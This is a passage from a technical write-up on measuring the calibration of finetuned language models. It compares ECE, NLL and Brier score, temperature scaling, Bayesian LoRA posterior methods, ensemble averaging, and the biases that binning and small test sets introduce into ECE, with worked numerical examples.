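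*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2011) proves that, for two outcomes, errors of equal size above and below the true probability have the same expected Brier score, but the less confident report has the better expected NLL. It also proves that the two scores must disagree about some pairs of unequal errors. If the true probability is 0.80, for example, a report of 0.93 is closer than a report of 0.65 and has the better Brier score (0.354 against 0.365), but the report of 0.65 has the better NLL (0.555 against 0.590). This disagreement doesn't depend on any difference in accuracy.

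Neither ranking is a mistake. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, stresses that a strictly proper score guarantees only that the true probabilities rank first, and that such scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently. Du recommends always including the logarithmic score, partly because it depends only on the probability given to what happened. This reason is weaker for two-option questions, where the Brier score also depends only on that probability.

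At any finite temperature, B still gets 80 answers right, so its ECE approaches 0.30 as its confidence approaches 0.50. Ashukha and colleagues write that constant uniform predictions minimise ECE, which would make an infinite temperature optimal. For B, this is true only at infinite temperature, where the options tie and the model has to guess.

### When confidence varies

B is unusually easy to repair with a single temperature because it has the same confidence in every answer. For the earlier model, with 60 answers at a confidence of 0.97 (85% right) and 40 at 0.57 (65% right), NLL is lowest at a temperature of about 1.95. This lowers the first confidence to 0.856, which is almost exactly right, but it also lowers the second to 0.536, so the gap between the second confidence and its accuracy grows from 0.08 to 0.11. ECE falls from 0.104 to 0.049, and the lowest it can reach at any temperature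 is 0.046, at 2.00.

Such small differences between the best temperatures also occur in real models. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) tests a decision encoder, a model that scores a list of options in one pass, on 270 questions with twelve options each. Before finetuning, the model closely resembled B, with an average confidence of 94.7%, an accuracy of 72.2% and an ECE of 0.225. Dividing the logits by a further 4.32 brought ECE down to its lowest value, 0.046, while NLL was lowest with a divisor of 4.04.

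Fitting a temperature by NLL can make calibration slightly worse if the model is already fairly well calibrated. *On-manifold Adversarial Data Augmentation Improves Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) reports this for an image classifier. The best temperature by NLL was 0.952, but a temperature of 1 gave a lower calibration error on a variant of ECE.

*Re-Examining Calibration* (2022) makes the more basic objection that a higher temperature lowers confidence in right and wrong answers alike. After scaling, B's confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.80, which is further from 1 on the 80 answers it got right and closer to 0 on the 20 it got wrong. The average of the two errors is 0.5 both before scaling, (0.01 + 0.99)/2, and after it, (0.20 + 0.80)/2. The objection is correct, but it applies more to B's lack of information than to temperature scaling. B is equally confident in its right and wrong answers,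 so no remapping of its probabilities could distinguish them.

### A perfect ECE with no information

Model C assigns 50% confidence to every answer and gets half of them right. Its scores match those of the base-rate model in the earlier true/false example, with an ECE of zero, an NLL of 0.693 and a Brier score of 0.50. Its ECE is as good as A's and much better than unscaled B's.

NLL correctly ranks C below A, but it ranks unscaled B last of the three models. B's NLL is 0.929 and C's is 0.693, although B gets 30 more questions right and C's answers are worthless.

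If "true" were the correct answer to 70 of the 100 questions, a model that always answered "true" with a confidence of 0.7 would match Model A on all four metrics. Model A's scores therefore show that it has learned something only if the correct answers are more evenly balanced than 70 to 30.

### How much one answer can change NLL

Suppose a model assigns the correct option a probability of 0.99 on 99 of 100 questions and 0.000001 on the last. The last question contributes −ln(0.000001)/100 = 13.8/100 = 0.138 to the NLL, and the other 99 contribute 0.010. One question accounts for 93% of the total NLL of 0.148. The model's accuracy is still 99%, its Brier score is 0.020 and its ECE is about 0.0001.

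A probability this small requires a logit gap of only 13.8, about three times B's. The effect is smaller on larger test sets, at 0.046 on the 299 validation questions of ARC-Challenge and 0.011 on WinoGrande's 1,267. Even so, a handful of such answers could decide a close comparison. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, warns that this could cause major problems where some labels are wrong, since a model then receives the full penalty for a confident right answer.

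Some evaluations limit the penalty by clipping, or replacing extreme probabilities with less extreme ones. *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2018) clips probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, so one question can add at most 6.9/100 = 0.069 to the average NLL of 100 questions. The limit in scikit-learn's `sklearn.metrics.log_loss` depends on numerical precision, so a probability of zero on the correct answer adds 0.36 with 64-bit numbers but 0.07 with 16-bit numbers. Two papers could therefore report different NLLs for the same predictions. Clipped NLL is also not strictly proper, because every probability beyond the limit gets the same score as the limit itself.

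### Why ECE follows the error rate in near-certain models

B's ECE of 0.19 is almost the same as its error rate of 0.20. This happens to any model whose confidence is close to 1 throughout. In each bin, let e be the error rate and s the amount by which average confidence falls short of 1. The gap between accuracy and confidence is |e − s|, which differs from e by at most s. Averaging over the bins gives

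|ECE − error rate| ≤ 1 − average confidence

For B, the right-hand side is 0.01. In a real case, the encoder in *Rigel-Ladon* had an average confidence of 99.3%, an error rate of 27.8% and an ECE of 27.1 points at the temperature stored with the model.

Higher accuracy therefore lowers ECE in such models even when their confidence doesn't change. If B got 85 questions right and stayed at 99% confidence, its ECE would fall from 0.19 to 0.14. A paper could report this as better calibration, although the model would be as certain as before about every answer, including its 15 mistakes. Comparing average confidence as well as ECE would show that only accuracy had changed.

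The Brier score of a near-certain model is close to twice its error rate (0.392 against 0.40 for B), because each wrong answer scores almost 2 and each right one almost 0. Accuracy, ECE and the Brier score then provide nearly the same information, and only NLL shows how extreme the mistakes are. The smallest Qwen3 model, with an accuracy of 60.1% on ARC-Challenge after ordinary finetuning, comes fairly close to this pattern, with a Brier score of 0.749 against 0.80 for twice its error rate. Its NLL was 3.964, or about 9.9 per wrong answer if the right answers contributed almost nothing. In that case, the model gave the correct option a probability of about 1 in 20,000 on a typical mistake.

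### Which changes move which metric

The table shows the effect of one change at a time. The temperature rows apply to a model like B, which has the same confidence in every answer. If confidence varies between answers, ECE can rise or fall. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) explains that when logit gaps grow, the error increases in overconfident bins whose accuracy stays the same, but can decrease in underconfident bins.

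| Change to the model | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature, up to the best value | Same | Falls | Falls | Falls | Confidence moves towards accuracy |
| Higher temperature, past the best value | Same | Rises | Rises | Rises | The model becomes underconfident |
| Lower temperature when already overconfident | Same | Rises towards the error rate | Rises without limit | Rises towards twice the error rate | Only NLL has no maximum penalty |
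| More right answers and much more confidence (A to B) | Rises | Rises | Rises | Falls | The larger calibration part outweighs the better refinement part only in NLL |
| More right answers at 99% confidence | Rises | Falls | Falls | Falls | Fewer answers are confident mistakes |
| Every answer of a calibrated model with varied confidence gets the average confidence | Same | Stays at zero | Rises | Rises | The probabilities no longer separate easy questions from hard ones |
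| On one of 100 questions, the correct option falls from 0.01 to one in a million | Same | Hardly changes | Rises by 0.092 | Rises by 0.0004 | The Brier penalty was already near its maximum |
| Probability moves from one wrong option to another, below the top option | Same | Same | Same | Can rise or fall | Only the Brier score depends on how wrong options share probability |

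## Why averaging posterior samples changes the scores

Averaging the predictions of several models drawn from a posterior changes the probabilities by a different amount on each question, depending on how much the sampled models disagree. It can also change the answers. Temperature scaling, by contrast, applies the same rule to every question and leaves all the answers unchanged.

By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a setting θ of the adapter weights is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that the model with those weights assigns to the training answers. Nobody can calculate this distribution exactly for millions of weights, so the four main methods approximate it with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution defined by a mean for each weight and a covariance matrix, which records how much each weight varies and which weights vary together. The methods differ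 in how they obtain the means and the covariance matrix.

### Laplace-LoRA and SWAG

Laplace-LoRA starts from an adapter trained in the ordinary way. Yang and colleagues treat its weights, θ̂, as the peak of the posterior. The slope at a peak is zero, so close to it the logarithm of the posterior is roughly a downward-curving quadratic, and the exponential of such a quadratic is a Gaussian. Its mean is θ̂ and its covariance is

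Σ = (F + cI)⁻¹

where F is the Fisher information, an estimate of how sharply the training loss curves around θ̂, c is the inverse of the prior variance and I is the identity matrix. For a single weight with c = 1, a curvature of 99 gives a standard deviation of 0.1 and a curvature of 3 gives 0.5. Weights that the training answers pin down therefore vary little, and the others vary more.

With 6 million adapter weights, F would have 36 trillion entries. Yang and colleagues keep only one block for each adapter matrix and approximate each block by a product of two smaller matrices (a method called KFAC). They choose c by maximising an estimate of how probable the training answers are under the prior, so the method needs no validation set.

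They also don't run the network with sampled weights. They replace it with a straight-line approximation around θ̂:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ̂) + J(θ − θ̂)

Here f(x; θ) is the list of answer logits for question x, and J contains the rate at which each logit changes with each weight. A linear function of a Gaussian is also Gaussian, so the logits for each question are Gaussian with mean f(x; θ̂) and covariance JΣJᵀ. The last step is to draw many sets of logits from this distribution, apply softmax to each and average the resulting probabilities.

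Suppose the trained adapter has a logit gap of 4.595 on a two-option question, which gives a confidence of 0.99. If the gap is Gaussian across posterior samples with a standard deviation of 1, the averaged confidence is about 0.98. If the standard deviation is 4, it is about 0.85. Averaging can therefore give different confidences to two questions that started with the same one, which no temperature could do. The answer stays the same, given enough samples. Because a Gaussian is symmetric, each draw above the mean gap has an equally likely mirror image below it, and the two probabilities average to something between 0.5 and the original confidence. This argument doesn't extend to four options, where the logits can have different variances.

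SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian) uses the weights' path during training instead of the curvature at the end. Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024) applied it to Llama 2 7B in *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*. They trained with a constant learning rate, half the maximum of the ordinary finetuning run, so that the weights kept moving around a good solution. They recorded the weights once per pass through the data and used the average of the recorded weights as the mean of the Gaussian.

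The covariance combines two estimates. The first is the variance of each weight separately. If a weight was 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 in three records, its mean is 1.0 and its variance is 0.027. The second uses deviations from the mean in the last few passes and includes how weights vary together. Onal and colleagues average the two estimates, then draw 15 sets of weights and run the full network with each. Larger learning rates move the weights further at each step, so the spread of the records depends partly on the learning rate and not only on the uncertainty left by the data.

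### BLoB and IVON

BLoB and IVON learn the mean and the spread of a Gaussian over the weights at the same time. Both add random noise to the weights at every training step and minimise the expected NLL plus a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the Gaussian and the prior.

In BLoB, Wang and colleagues give each entry of the adapter matrix A a mean m and a standard deviation ω. At each step they draw a standard normal number ε and use the weight m + ωε. The loss then depends on ω as well as m, so backpropagation, the usual procedure for calculating how the loss changes with each weight, can adjust both. Apart from a constant, the penalty for one weight is

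(m² + ω²) / (2s²) − ln ω

where s is the standard deviation of the prior. By itself, this is lowest when m = 0 and ω = s. The NLL is usually lower with less noise on the weights that matter for the answers. Training therefore tends to leave ω small for those weights and closer to s for the rest.

The other matrix, B, starts at zero as usual and has no noise. Noise in both matrices would disturb the pretrained model from the first step, and Wang and colleagues argue that estimating the loss accurately would then require impractically many samples. With B fixed at its trained value, the full weight matrix has a Gaussian distribution with mean W₀ + BM, where M contains the means of A.

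IVON (improved variational online Newton) replaces the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. The usual choice, AdamW, keeps a scale for each weight that adapts the size of its steps. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, designed IVON so that this scale, h, also gives the variance. For each weight, a training step goes as follows:

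1. Draw a value θ from the current Gaussian, with mean m and standard deviation σ, and calculate the gradient g of the loss there.
2. Estimate the curvature as g(θ − m)/σ².
3. Update running averages of the gradient and of the curvature h, with a small correction that keeps h + δ positive.
4. Move m against the averaged gradient, with smaller steps where h is large.
5. Set σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ)).

The estimate in step 2 works because curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes with distance. If the gradient is g₀ at m and the curvature is k, the gradient at θ is g₀ + k(θ − m). Multiplying by (θ − m)/σ² and averaging over many draws removes the g₀ term, since θ − m averages to zero, and leaves k.

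The constant δ is the weight decay, which acts as the prior. Setting λ to the number of training questions is meant to give the standard posterior, and the variance 1/(λh + λδ) then has the same form as Laplace-LoRA's variance for a single weight. A larger λ makes the Gaussian narrower, and quadrupling λ halves every σ. Unlike Laplace-LoRA, IVON ignores correlations between weights.

In *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2024) used IVON to finetune both adapter matrices of Llama 2 7B. They point out that the product of two Gaussian matrices isn't Gaussian. The mean of BA is still the product of the two means, because the entries are independent. They can multiply all the variances by a number τ at test time. With τ = 0 every sample is the posterior-mean model, and τ = 1 gives the full sample ensemble. In *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, Cong,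 Daheim and colleagues (2025) later set the 10% of weights with the largest variance in each matrix to zero after training, so their "@mean" model isn't exactly the mean of the learned Gaussian.

| Method | Weights that vary | Posterior-mean model | Source of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | A and B | The ordinary finetuned adapter | Curvature of the loss after training |
| SWAG | A and B | Average of weights recorded during training | Movement of the weights during training |
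| BLoB | A only | An adapter trained with noise | Learned together with the mean |
| IVON | A and B | An adapter trained with noise | The optimiser's running estimate of curvature |

Laplace-LoRA's posterior-mean model is the ordinary finetuned model, so comparing it with the sample ensemble compares ordinary finetuning with averaging. The other three methods train differently, so their posterior-mean models already differ from an ordinary adapter. Any improvement they show over ordinary finetuning could come from the training, the averaging or both.

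### The guarantees for NLL and the Brier score

The exact Bayesian prediction averages over every possible setting of the weights, each counted according to its posterior probability. In practice, researchers draw N settings and compute

p̄(y | x) = (1/N) Σₙ p(y | x, θₙ)

The members of the ensemble are the N sampled models, and N is 10 in BLoB, the IVON adapter studies and *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*.

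For NLL, a guarantee follows from Jensen's inequality, which concerns convex functions (those that curve upwards everywhere). The function −ln p is convex, so it never falls below any of its tangents. Let pₙ be the probability that member n gives to the correct option and p̄ the average of these. The tangent at p̄ gives

−ln pₙ ≥ −ln p̄ − (pₙ − p̄)/p̄

Averaging over the members removes the last term, because deviations from an average sum to zero. The members' average NLL is therefore at least −ln p̄, the NLL of the ensemble. The two are equal only if every member gives the correct option the same probability. Since the inequality holds for each question, it also holds for the whole test set.

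The result for the Brier score is an exact equation. For each option, write a member's error as the ensemble's error plus the member's deviation from the ensemble:

pₙₖ − tₖ = (p̄ₖ − tₖ) + (pₙₖ − p̄ₖ)

Squaring this and averaging over the members removes the cross term, again because the deviations add up to zero. Summing over the options then gives

members' average Brier score = Brier score of the ensemble + spread

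where the spread is the average over members of Σₖ (pₙₖ − p̄ₖ)². *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), which applies the equation to averaged AI forecasts, credits it to Krogh and Vedelsby in 1994.

Suppose three members give the correct answer to a two-option question probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3:

| | Probability of the correct option | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.02 |
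| Member 2 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.02 |
| Member 3 | 0.3 | 1.204 | 0.98 |
| Average of the three scores | – | 0.472 | 0.34 |
| Ensemble | 0.7 | 0.357 | 0.18 |

The spread is 2 × (0.2² + 0.2² + 0.4²)/3 = 0.16, exactly the difference between 0.34 and 0.18.

If the other option were correct, the spread would still be 0.16, but averaging would lower NLL from a members' average of 1.654 to 1.204, a gain of 0.450 instead of 0.115. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) proves that for averaged probabilities, the gain in NLL depends on which answer is correct. Averaging therefore improves NLL especially when most members are confidently wrong and a few are not.

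The equation for the Brier score also shows how much additional samples can help. If the samples are independent draws from a posterior that gives 0.9 two-thirds of the time and 0.3 otherwise, the expected Brier score of N samples is 0.18 + 0.16/N. It is 0.34 for one sample, 0.212 for five and 0.196 for ten. For any posterior, ten samples bring 90% of the reduction that infinitely many would. Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, prove more generally that adding another member of the same kind to an ensemble never increases the expected loss for any convex loss, including NLL and the Brier score.

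### What the guarantees leave out

Both results compare the ensemble with its average member. In the table, two of the three members score better than the ensemble, so a user who could identify one of those two would get better scores by using it alone.

The posterior-mean model, which isn't a member of the ensemble, averages the weights and makes one prediction, while the ensemble averages its members' predictions. The two would agree if probabilities were a linear function of the weights, but softmax alone is enough to make them differ.

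In the example, the members' logit gaps are 2.197, 2.197 and −0.847. Suppose the logits are linear in the weights, as Laplace-LoRA assumes, and the three samples happen to average to the posterior mean. The posterior-mean model then has a logit gap of 1.182, which gives the correct option a probability of 0.765. Its NLL is 0.267 and its Brier score is 0.110, both better than the ensemble's. If the other option were correct, the ensemble would have the better NLL (1.204 against 1.450) and Brier score (0.98 against 1.17).

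Over many such questions, which model scores better depends on how often the favored option is correct, and the break-even point is about 73% for both scores. Below that rate the ensemble scores better because the posterior-mean model's 0.765 is too high, and above it the posterior-mean model scores better because the ensemble's 0.7 is too low. In a real network the logits aren't linear in the weights, so the posterior-mean model's probability could lie outside the range of the members' probabilities. Comparing the two models therefore requires experiments, since there is no theorem about the members that settles which is better.

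Neither result applies to accuracy. Suppose three members give the correct one of two options probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10. Two of them answer correctly, but the third lowers the average to 0.40, so the ensemble answers wrongly. NLL still improves, from an average of 1.166 across the members to 0.916 for the ensemble, and the Brier score improves from 0.81 to 0.72.

Adding members to an ensemble isn't guaranteed to improve accuracy, because the corresponding loss (0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one) isn't convex. Mattei and Garreau show that, under some conditions, adding members eventually raises accuracy on questions that an infinitely large ensemble would get right and lowers it on questions that ensemble would get wrong. They observed this pattern with a network that classified skin lesions as benign or melanoma. NLL fell steadily as the ensemble grew, but overall accuracy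 had no clear trend because gains on one group of images offset losses on the other.

### Why averaging lowers confidence

The ensemble's confidence is the average of the probabilities that its members give to the ensemble's answer. No member can give that answer a probability above its own confidence, so the ensemble's confidence never exceeds the members' average confidence. The two are equal only when all members choose the same answer. In the example with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the members' confidences are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, which average 0.83, while the ensemble's is 0.7.

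Averaging posterior samples helps when the samples are overconfident, as finetuned adapters often are, but only where they disagree. If every sample gives the same wrong answer with a confidence of 0.99, the ensemble will too.

Averaging can also turn calibrated members into an underconfident ensemble. Suppose two members answer true/false questions, and "true" is the correct answer to half of them. Each member is right 80% of the time and always has confidence 0.8, so its ECE is zero. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 64% of questions, both are wrong on 4%, and they disagree on the other 32%.

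Suppose two posterior samples answer questions with two options, each with a confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of 80%, and their errors are independent. When the samples agree, the averaged confidence is still 0.8, but the answer is right 64/68 of the time, or 94%. When they disagree, the average gives each option a probability of 0.5, so the ensemble's answer is random.

| | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
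|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each member | 80% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.320 |
| Ensemble | 80% | 0.70 | 0.096 | 0.429 | 0.262 |
| Ensemble, temperature 0.5 | 80% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.374 | 0.235 |

Averaging worsens ECE but improves both negative log-likelihood and the Brier score. The ensemble separates reliable answers from guesses, which neither member could do, and this improves the two scores more than the loss of calibration worsens them. A temperature of 0.5 raises the ensemble's confidence of 0.8 to 0.94 and leaves 0.5 unchanged, which removes the calibration error.

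Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, prove that this holds beyond the example. They compare a two-option model's actual Brier score with its implied score, the one it would get on average if its probabilities were correct. The actual score minus the implied score is zero for a calibrated model, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. Averaging lowers the actual score by the spread and raises the implied score by the same amount. The difference therefore falls by twice the spread, so the average of calibrated members can't be calibrated unless the members are identical. In the example, the spread is 0.058, and the actual score of 0.262 is 0.116 below the implied score of 0.378.

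The same effect appeared in image classifiers they trained on blends of two images, a technique that tends to make networks underconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, single models sampled with SWAG had an ECE of 3.3%, and the ensemble of twenty had 5.5%. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) reaches the same conclusion and recommends calibrating the ensemble's prediction, not its members. Rahaman and Thiery likewise average first and then fit one temperature. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) explains that applying the temperature after averaging also keeps the ensemble's answer the same, whereas applying it to the members beforehand can change the answer.

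Samples from one adapter posterior are probably much less independent than the two members in this example. They share the pretrained model and the training questions, and their weights lie around the same mean, so they should often make the same mistakes. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right, and averaging them is less likely to make the ensemble underconfident.

### Averaging logits instead

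Some ensembles average the members' logits and apply softmax once at the end. The result can be more confident than the members are on average, which can't happen when probabilities are averaged. Suppose there are two options, and two members give the first one probabilities of 0.99 and 0.40. The second member gives the other option 0.60, so the members' average confidence is 0.795. Averaging the probabilities for the first option gives 0.695. Averaging its logit gaps, 4.595 and −0.405, gives 2.095, which corresponds to a probability of 0.890.

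Averaging logits is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to one, so a posterior sample with an extreme probability has much more influence than it does when probabilities are averaged. For example, if two samples assign probabilities of 0.40 and 0.9999 to the same class in a two-class task, averaging the probabilities gives 0.70, while averaging the logits gives 0.988.

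The guarantees change too:

| | NLL if the option is correct | NLL if it is wrong | Brier if the option is correct | Brier if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' average score | 0.463 | 2.558 | 0.360 | 1.140 |
| Averaged probabilities | 0.364 | 1.187 | 0.186 | 0.966 |
| Averaged logits | 0.116 | 2.211 | 0.024 | 1.586 |

NLL is convex in the logits as well as in the probabilities, so averaging logits never gives a worse NLL than the members' average NLL. In this example, the gain is 0.347 whichever option is correct. The Brier score isn't convex in the logits, and here averaging them makes it worse than the members' average Brier score if the option is wrong. Averaging logits works well when the most confident member is right, but an overconfident member's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right.

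Averaging probabilities and averaging logits can also lead to different answers. Suppose three members assign probabilities of 0.99, 0.30 and 0.15 to the correct option on a two-option question. Averaging probabilities gives that option 0.48, so the ensemble picks the wrong answer, while averaging logits gives it 0.66, so the ensemble picks the right one. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) found that averaging logits was more accurate at every ensemble size from two to eight on CREMA-D, a dataset of acted emotions in sound and video. Those ensembles combine models for different kinds of input, so a confident member's input may contain evidence that the others' inputs lack. Samples of one adapter all receive the same question, so the result may not apply to them.

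Laplace-LoRA samples logits centered on those of the trained adapter. Averaging enough of these logits would therefore reproduce the adapter's overconfident prediction, which sampling is meant to correct.

BLoB, IVON and Laplace-LoRA all average probabilities over their posterior samples, but papers combine separately trained adapters in different ways. Wang and colleagues average the logits of three adapters for the ensemble baseline in *BLoB*, while Samplawski and colleagues average the probabilities of ten in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*. Two "deep ensemble" results can therefore differ in confidence, and even in accuracy, when the individual adapters are equally good.

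## How bins, small test sets and disputed labels distort ECE

A test set gives only an estimate of a model's accuracy in each bin. ECE uses absolute gaps, so chance errors in these estimates raise it in either direction. Even a perfectly calibrated model therefore usually has an ECE above zero. Bins can also hide real miscalibration, and majority-vote labels can make good probabilities look miscalibrated.

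### Why a calibrated model has an ECE above zero

Suppose a calibrated model answers 20 questions with a confidence of 0.7. It should get 14 right, but it could easily get 12 or 16, and either result is a gap of 0.10. For a bin with n questions and a true accuracy of p, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Its distribution is roughly Gaussian, so the average absolute error is √(2/π) times that:

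expected gap ≈ √(2p(1 − p) / (πn))

If the 299 validation questions of ARC-Challenge were spread evenly over 15 bins, each bin would have about 20. At p = 0.7, the expected gap would be 8.2 points (0.082). WinoGrande's 1,267 questions would put about 84 in each bin, for an expected gap of 4.0 points. Halving the expected gap takes four times as many questions.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, showed this effect in a simulation. They gave a perfectly calibrated model the confidence levels of a real image classifier, drew a million test sets of 200 items and computed ECE with 15 bins. The ECE was consistently well above zero.

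Real predictions aren't spread evenly, and this usually lowers the figure. On two-option questions, confidence is at least 0.5, so the seven lowest of 15 equal-width bins are always empty. Finetuned models also give many answers a confidence close to 1, where p(1 − p) is small. If wₘ is the share of the N test questions in bin m, and pₘ is the accuracy there, a calibrated model has

expected ECE ≈ √(2/(πN)) × Σₘ √(wₘ pₘ(1 − pₘ))

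Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 80% of its answers a confidence of about 0.97, and the rest are spread evenly over six bins with an accuracy of about 0.6. Its expected ECE is then 3.2 percentage points on 299 questions and 1.5 on 1,267. If all its answers were in one bin at 0.97, the expected ECE would be 0.8 and 0.4 points.

A simulation using a model's actual confidences can estimate the ECE it would get if it were perfectly calibrated. Each repetition randomly marks every answer right with a probability equal to its confidence and computes ECE, and the estimate is the average over many repetitions.

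### How this compares with reported differences

Cong and colleagues (2025) finetuned Llama 3.2 3B on the six usual datasets. The table compares their results on five of them with the expected ECE of a calibrated model. All values are in points. The three Bayesian methods average predictions over the posterior.

| Dataset | Questions | Calibrated, clustered as above | Calibrated, evenly spread | Ordinary finetuning | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB | IVON |
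|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 299 | 3.2 | 8.2 | 25.4 | 11.4 | 5.9 | 14.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 16.3 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 570 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 10.5 | 15.1 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| WinoGrande-M | 1,267 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 20.9 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 13.9 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 10.2 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.2 |

The values for ordinary finetuning are far above both calibrated columns, so chance can't explain them. But a calibrated model could produce the best Bayesian results on OpenBookQA (3.8 for BLoB and 4.6 for Laplace-LoRA) and ARC-Easy (4.1 for BLoB and 4.6 for IVON). The small difference within each pair is therefore poor evidence that one method is better calibrated than the other.

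Chance also distorts comparisons because it adds more to the ECE of a well-calibrated model than to that of a poorly calibrated one. With 20 questions in each bin and an accuracy of 0.7, true gaps of 0, 5, 10 and 20 points have expected measured gaps of 8.2, 9.1, 11.8 and 20.2. When the true gap is large, chance errors mostly average out. When it is small, they often reverse its sign, and taking the absolute value makes the reversed gap positive. Reducing the true gap from 5 points to 0 would therefore lower the expected measured gap by only about one point.

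*The Confidence Trap* (2026) tested how a language model's measured ECE varies with test set size by drawing 100 subsets at each of several sizes from WinoBias, a dataset of 771 sentences for testing gender bias. Average ECE fell from 26.3 points with 50 sentences to 24.0 with 500, and its standard deviation fell from 3.8 to 0.8. The drop in the average is modest, as expected when the true error is so large. The standard deviation of 0.8 probably understates the variation between independent test sets of 500 sentences, because subsets of that size drawn from the same 771 sentences overlap heavily.

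### When gaps cancel inside a bin

Binning can also make ECE too low. Suppose a model gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.899 and gets 40 right (80%), and gives another 50 a confidence of 0.901 and gets them all right. With 15 equal-width bins, all 100 answers share the bin from 0.867 to 0.933. Their average confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so ECE is zero. With ten bins, a boundary at 0.9 separates the two groups. Each group has a gap of 0.099 between confidence and accuracy, so ECE is 9.9 points.

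Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data, binning can lower the calibration error but never raise it. They also show that for any set of bins there is a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. In their experiment with an image classifier on ImageNet, 15 bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02, and finer bins showed that the true figure was at least twice as high. (They use the square root of the average squared gap, but report the same pattern for ECE.)

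Using more bins reduces the cancelling of gaps within each bin, but it also increases sampling noise because each bin holds fewer questions. If answers are spread evenly across bins, the expected ECE of a calibrated model grows with the square root of the number of bins, from 4.7 points with five bins to 8.2 with 15 on ARC-Challenge. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) cites theoretical work in which the error of binned ECE shrinks only with the cube root of the number of questions, so halving the error takes eight times as many questions. It adds that ECE can differ significantly between 10 and 14 bins.

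### Equal-count bins

The simplest remedy is to sort the answers by confidence and split them into bins that each hold the same number of answers, keeping the ECE formula unchanged. Roelofs and colleagues found that this reduces bias compared with equal-width bins. It also separates answers that equal-width bins group together, such as those with confidences of 0.94 and 0.9999.

Researchers still have to choose the number of bins. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) calculates it from the number of questions N, rounding log₂N + 1 up to a whole number, with a minimum of five. This gives 11 bins for its 1,000 questions, and would give 10 for ARC-Challenge and 12 for WinoGrande.

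Roelofs and colleagues use the data to choose the number of bins. Their method, ECE-sweep, starts with two equal-count bins and adds one at a time until accuracy falls from one bin to the next as confidence rises. It then goes back to the previous number of bins. They reason that a sensible model shouldn't be less accurate when it is more confident, so a fall is probably noise.

To test whether the choice of estimator affects decisions, they asked which of three recalibration methods had the lowest error for each of ten image models. Standard ECE gave the same answer as a reference estimate for three models, and ECE-sweep did for seven. The reference came from curves fitted to the data, so it may not have been right every time. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE-sweep for all its language-model results.

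### Subtracting the bias

Another approach estimates how much chance adds to the gaps and subtracts it. For squared gaps, there is a simple formula, which Kumar and colleagues take from meteorology. In each bin with n questions, the corrected squared gap is

(conf − acc)² − acc(1 − acc)/(n − 1)

If 20 answers have an average confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.8, the squared gap is 0.0100 and the correction is 0.0084. Chance alone would therefore produce most of the apparent ten-point gap. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of questions needed for a reliable estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins, not linearly.

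There is no such formula for the absolute gaps in ECE, so they use simulation:

1. Compute ECE in the ordinary way.
2. For each bin, draw a new accuracy from a Gaussian centered on the measured one, with variance acc(1 − acc)/n.
3. Recompute ECE with the new accuracies, and average the result over many draws.
4. Subtract the increase over the original ECE from the original ECE.

In their image experiments, the corrected estimate was closer than ordinary ECE to the value for the full test set, especially with many bins or few images. They call the method a heuristic, and it corrects too little when a model is well calibrated, because the simulation starts from gaps that already contain chance errors and treats those gaps as partly real. For a perfectly calibrated model, the draws raise ECE by a factor of about √2 on average, so the correction removes only about 41% of the bias. On ARC-Challenge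 with evenly spread answers, it would reduce an ECE of 8.2 points to 4.8.

Roelofs and colleagues found that the formula for squared gaps was less biased than ECE-sweep for perfectly calibrated models but more biased for miscalibrated ones. Neither version of the correction can recover gaps that cancelled inside a bin.

### Smooth ECE

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace the bins with a moving average. Each answer has a residual, which is 1 minus its confidence if it is right and 0 minus its confidence if it is wrong. At every point t between 0 and 1, they average the residuals of all N answers with weights from a bell curve K of width σ, so that answers with confidence near t count most:

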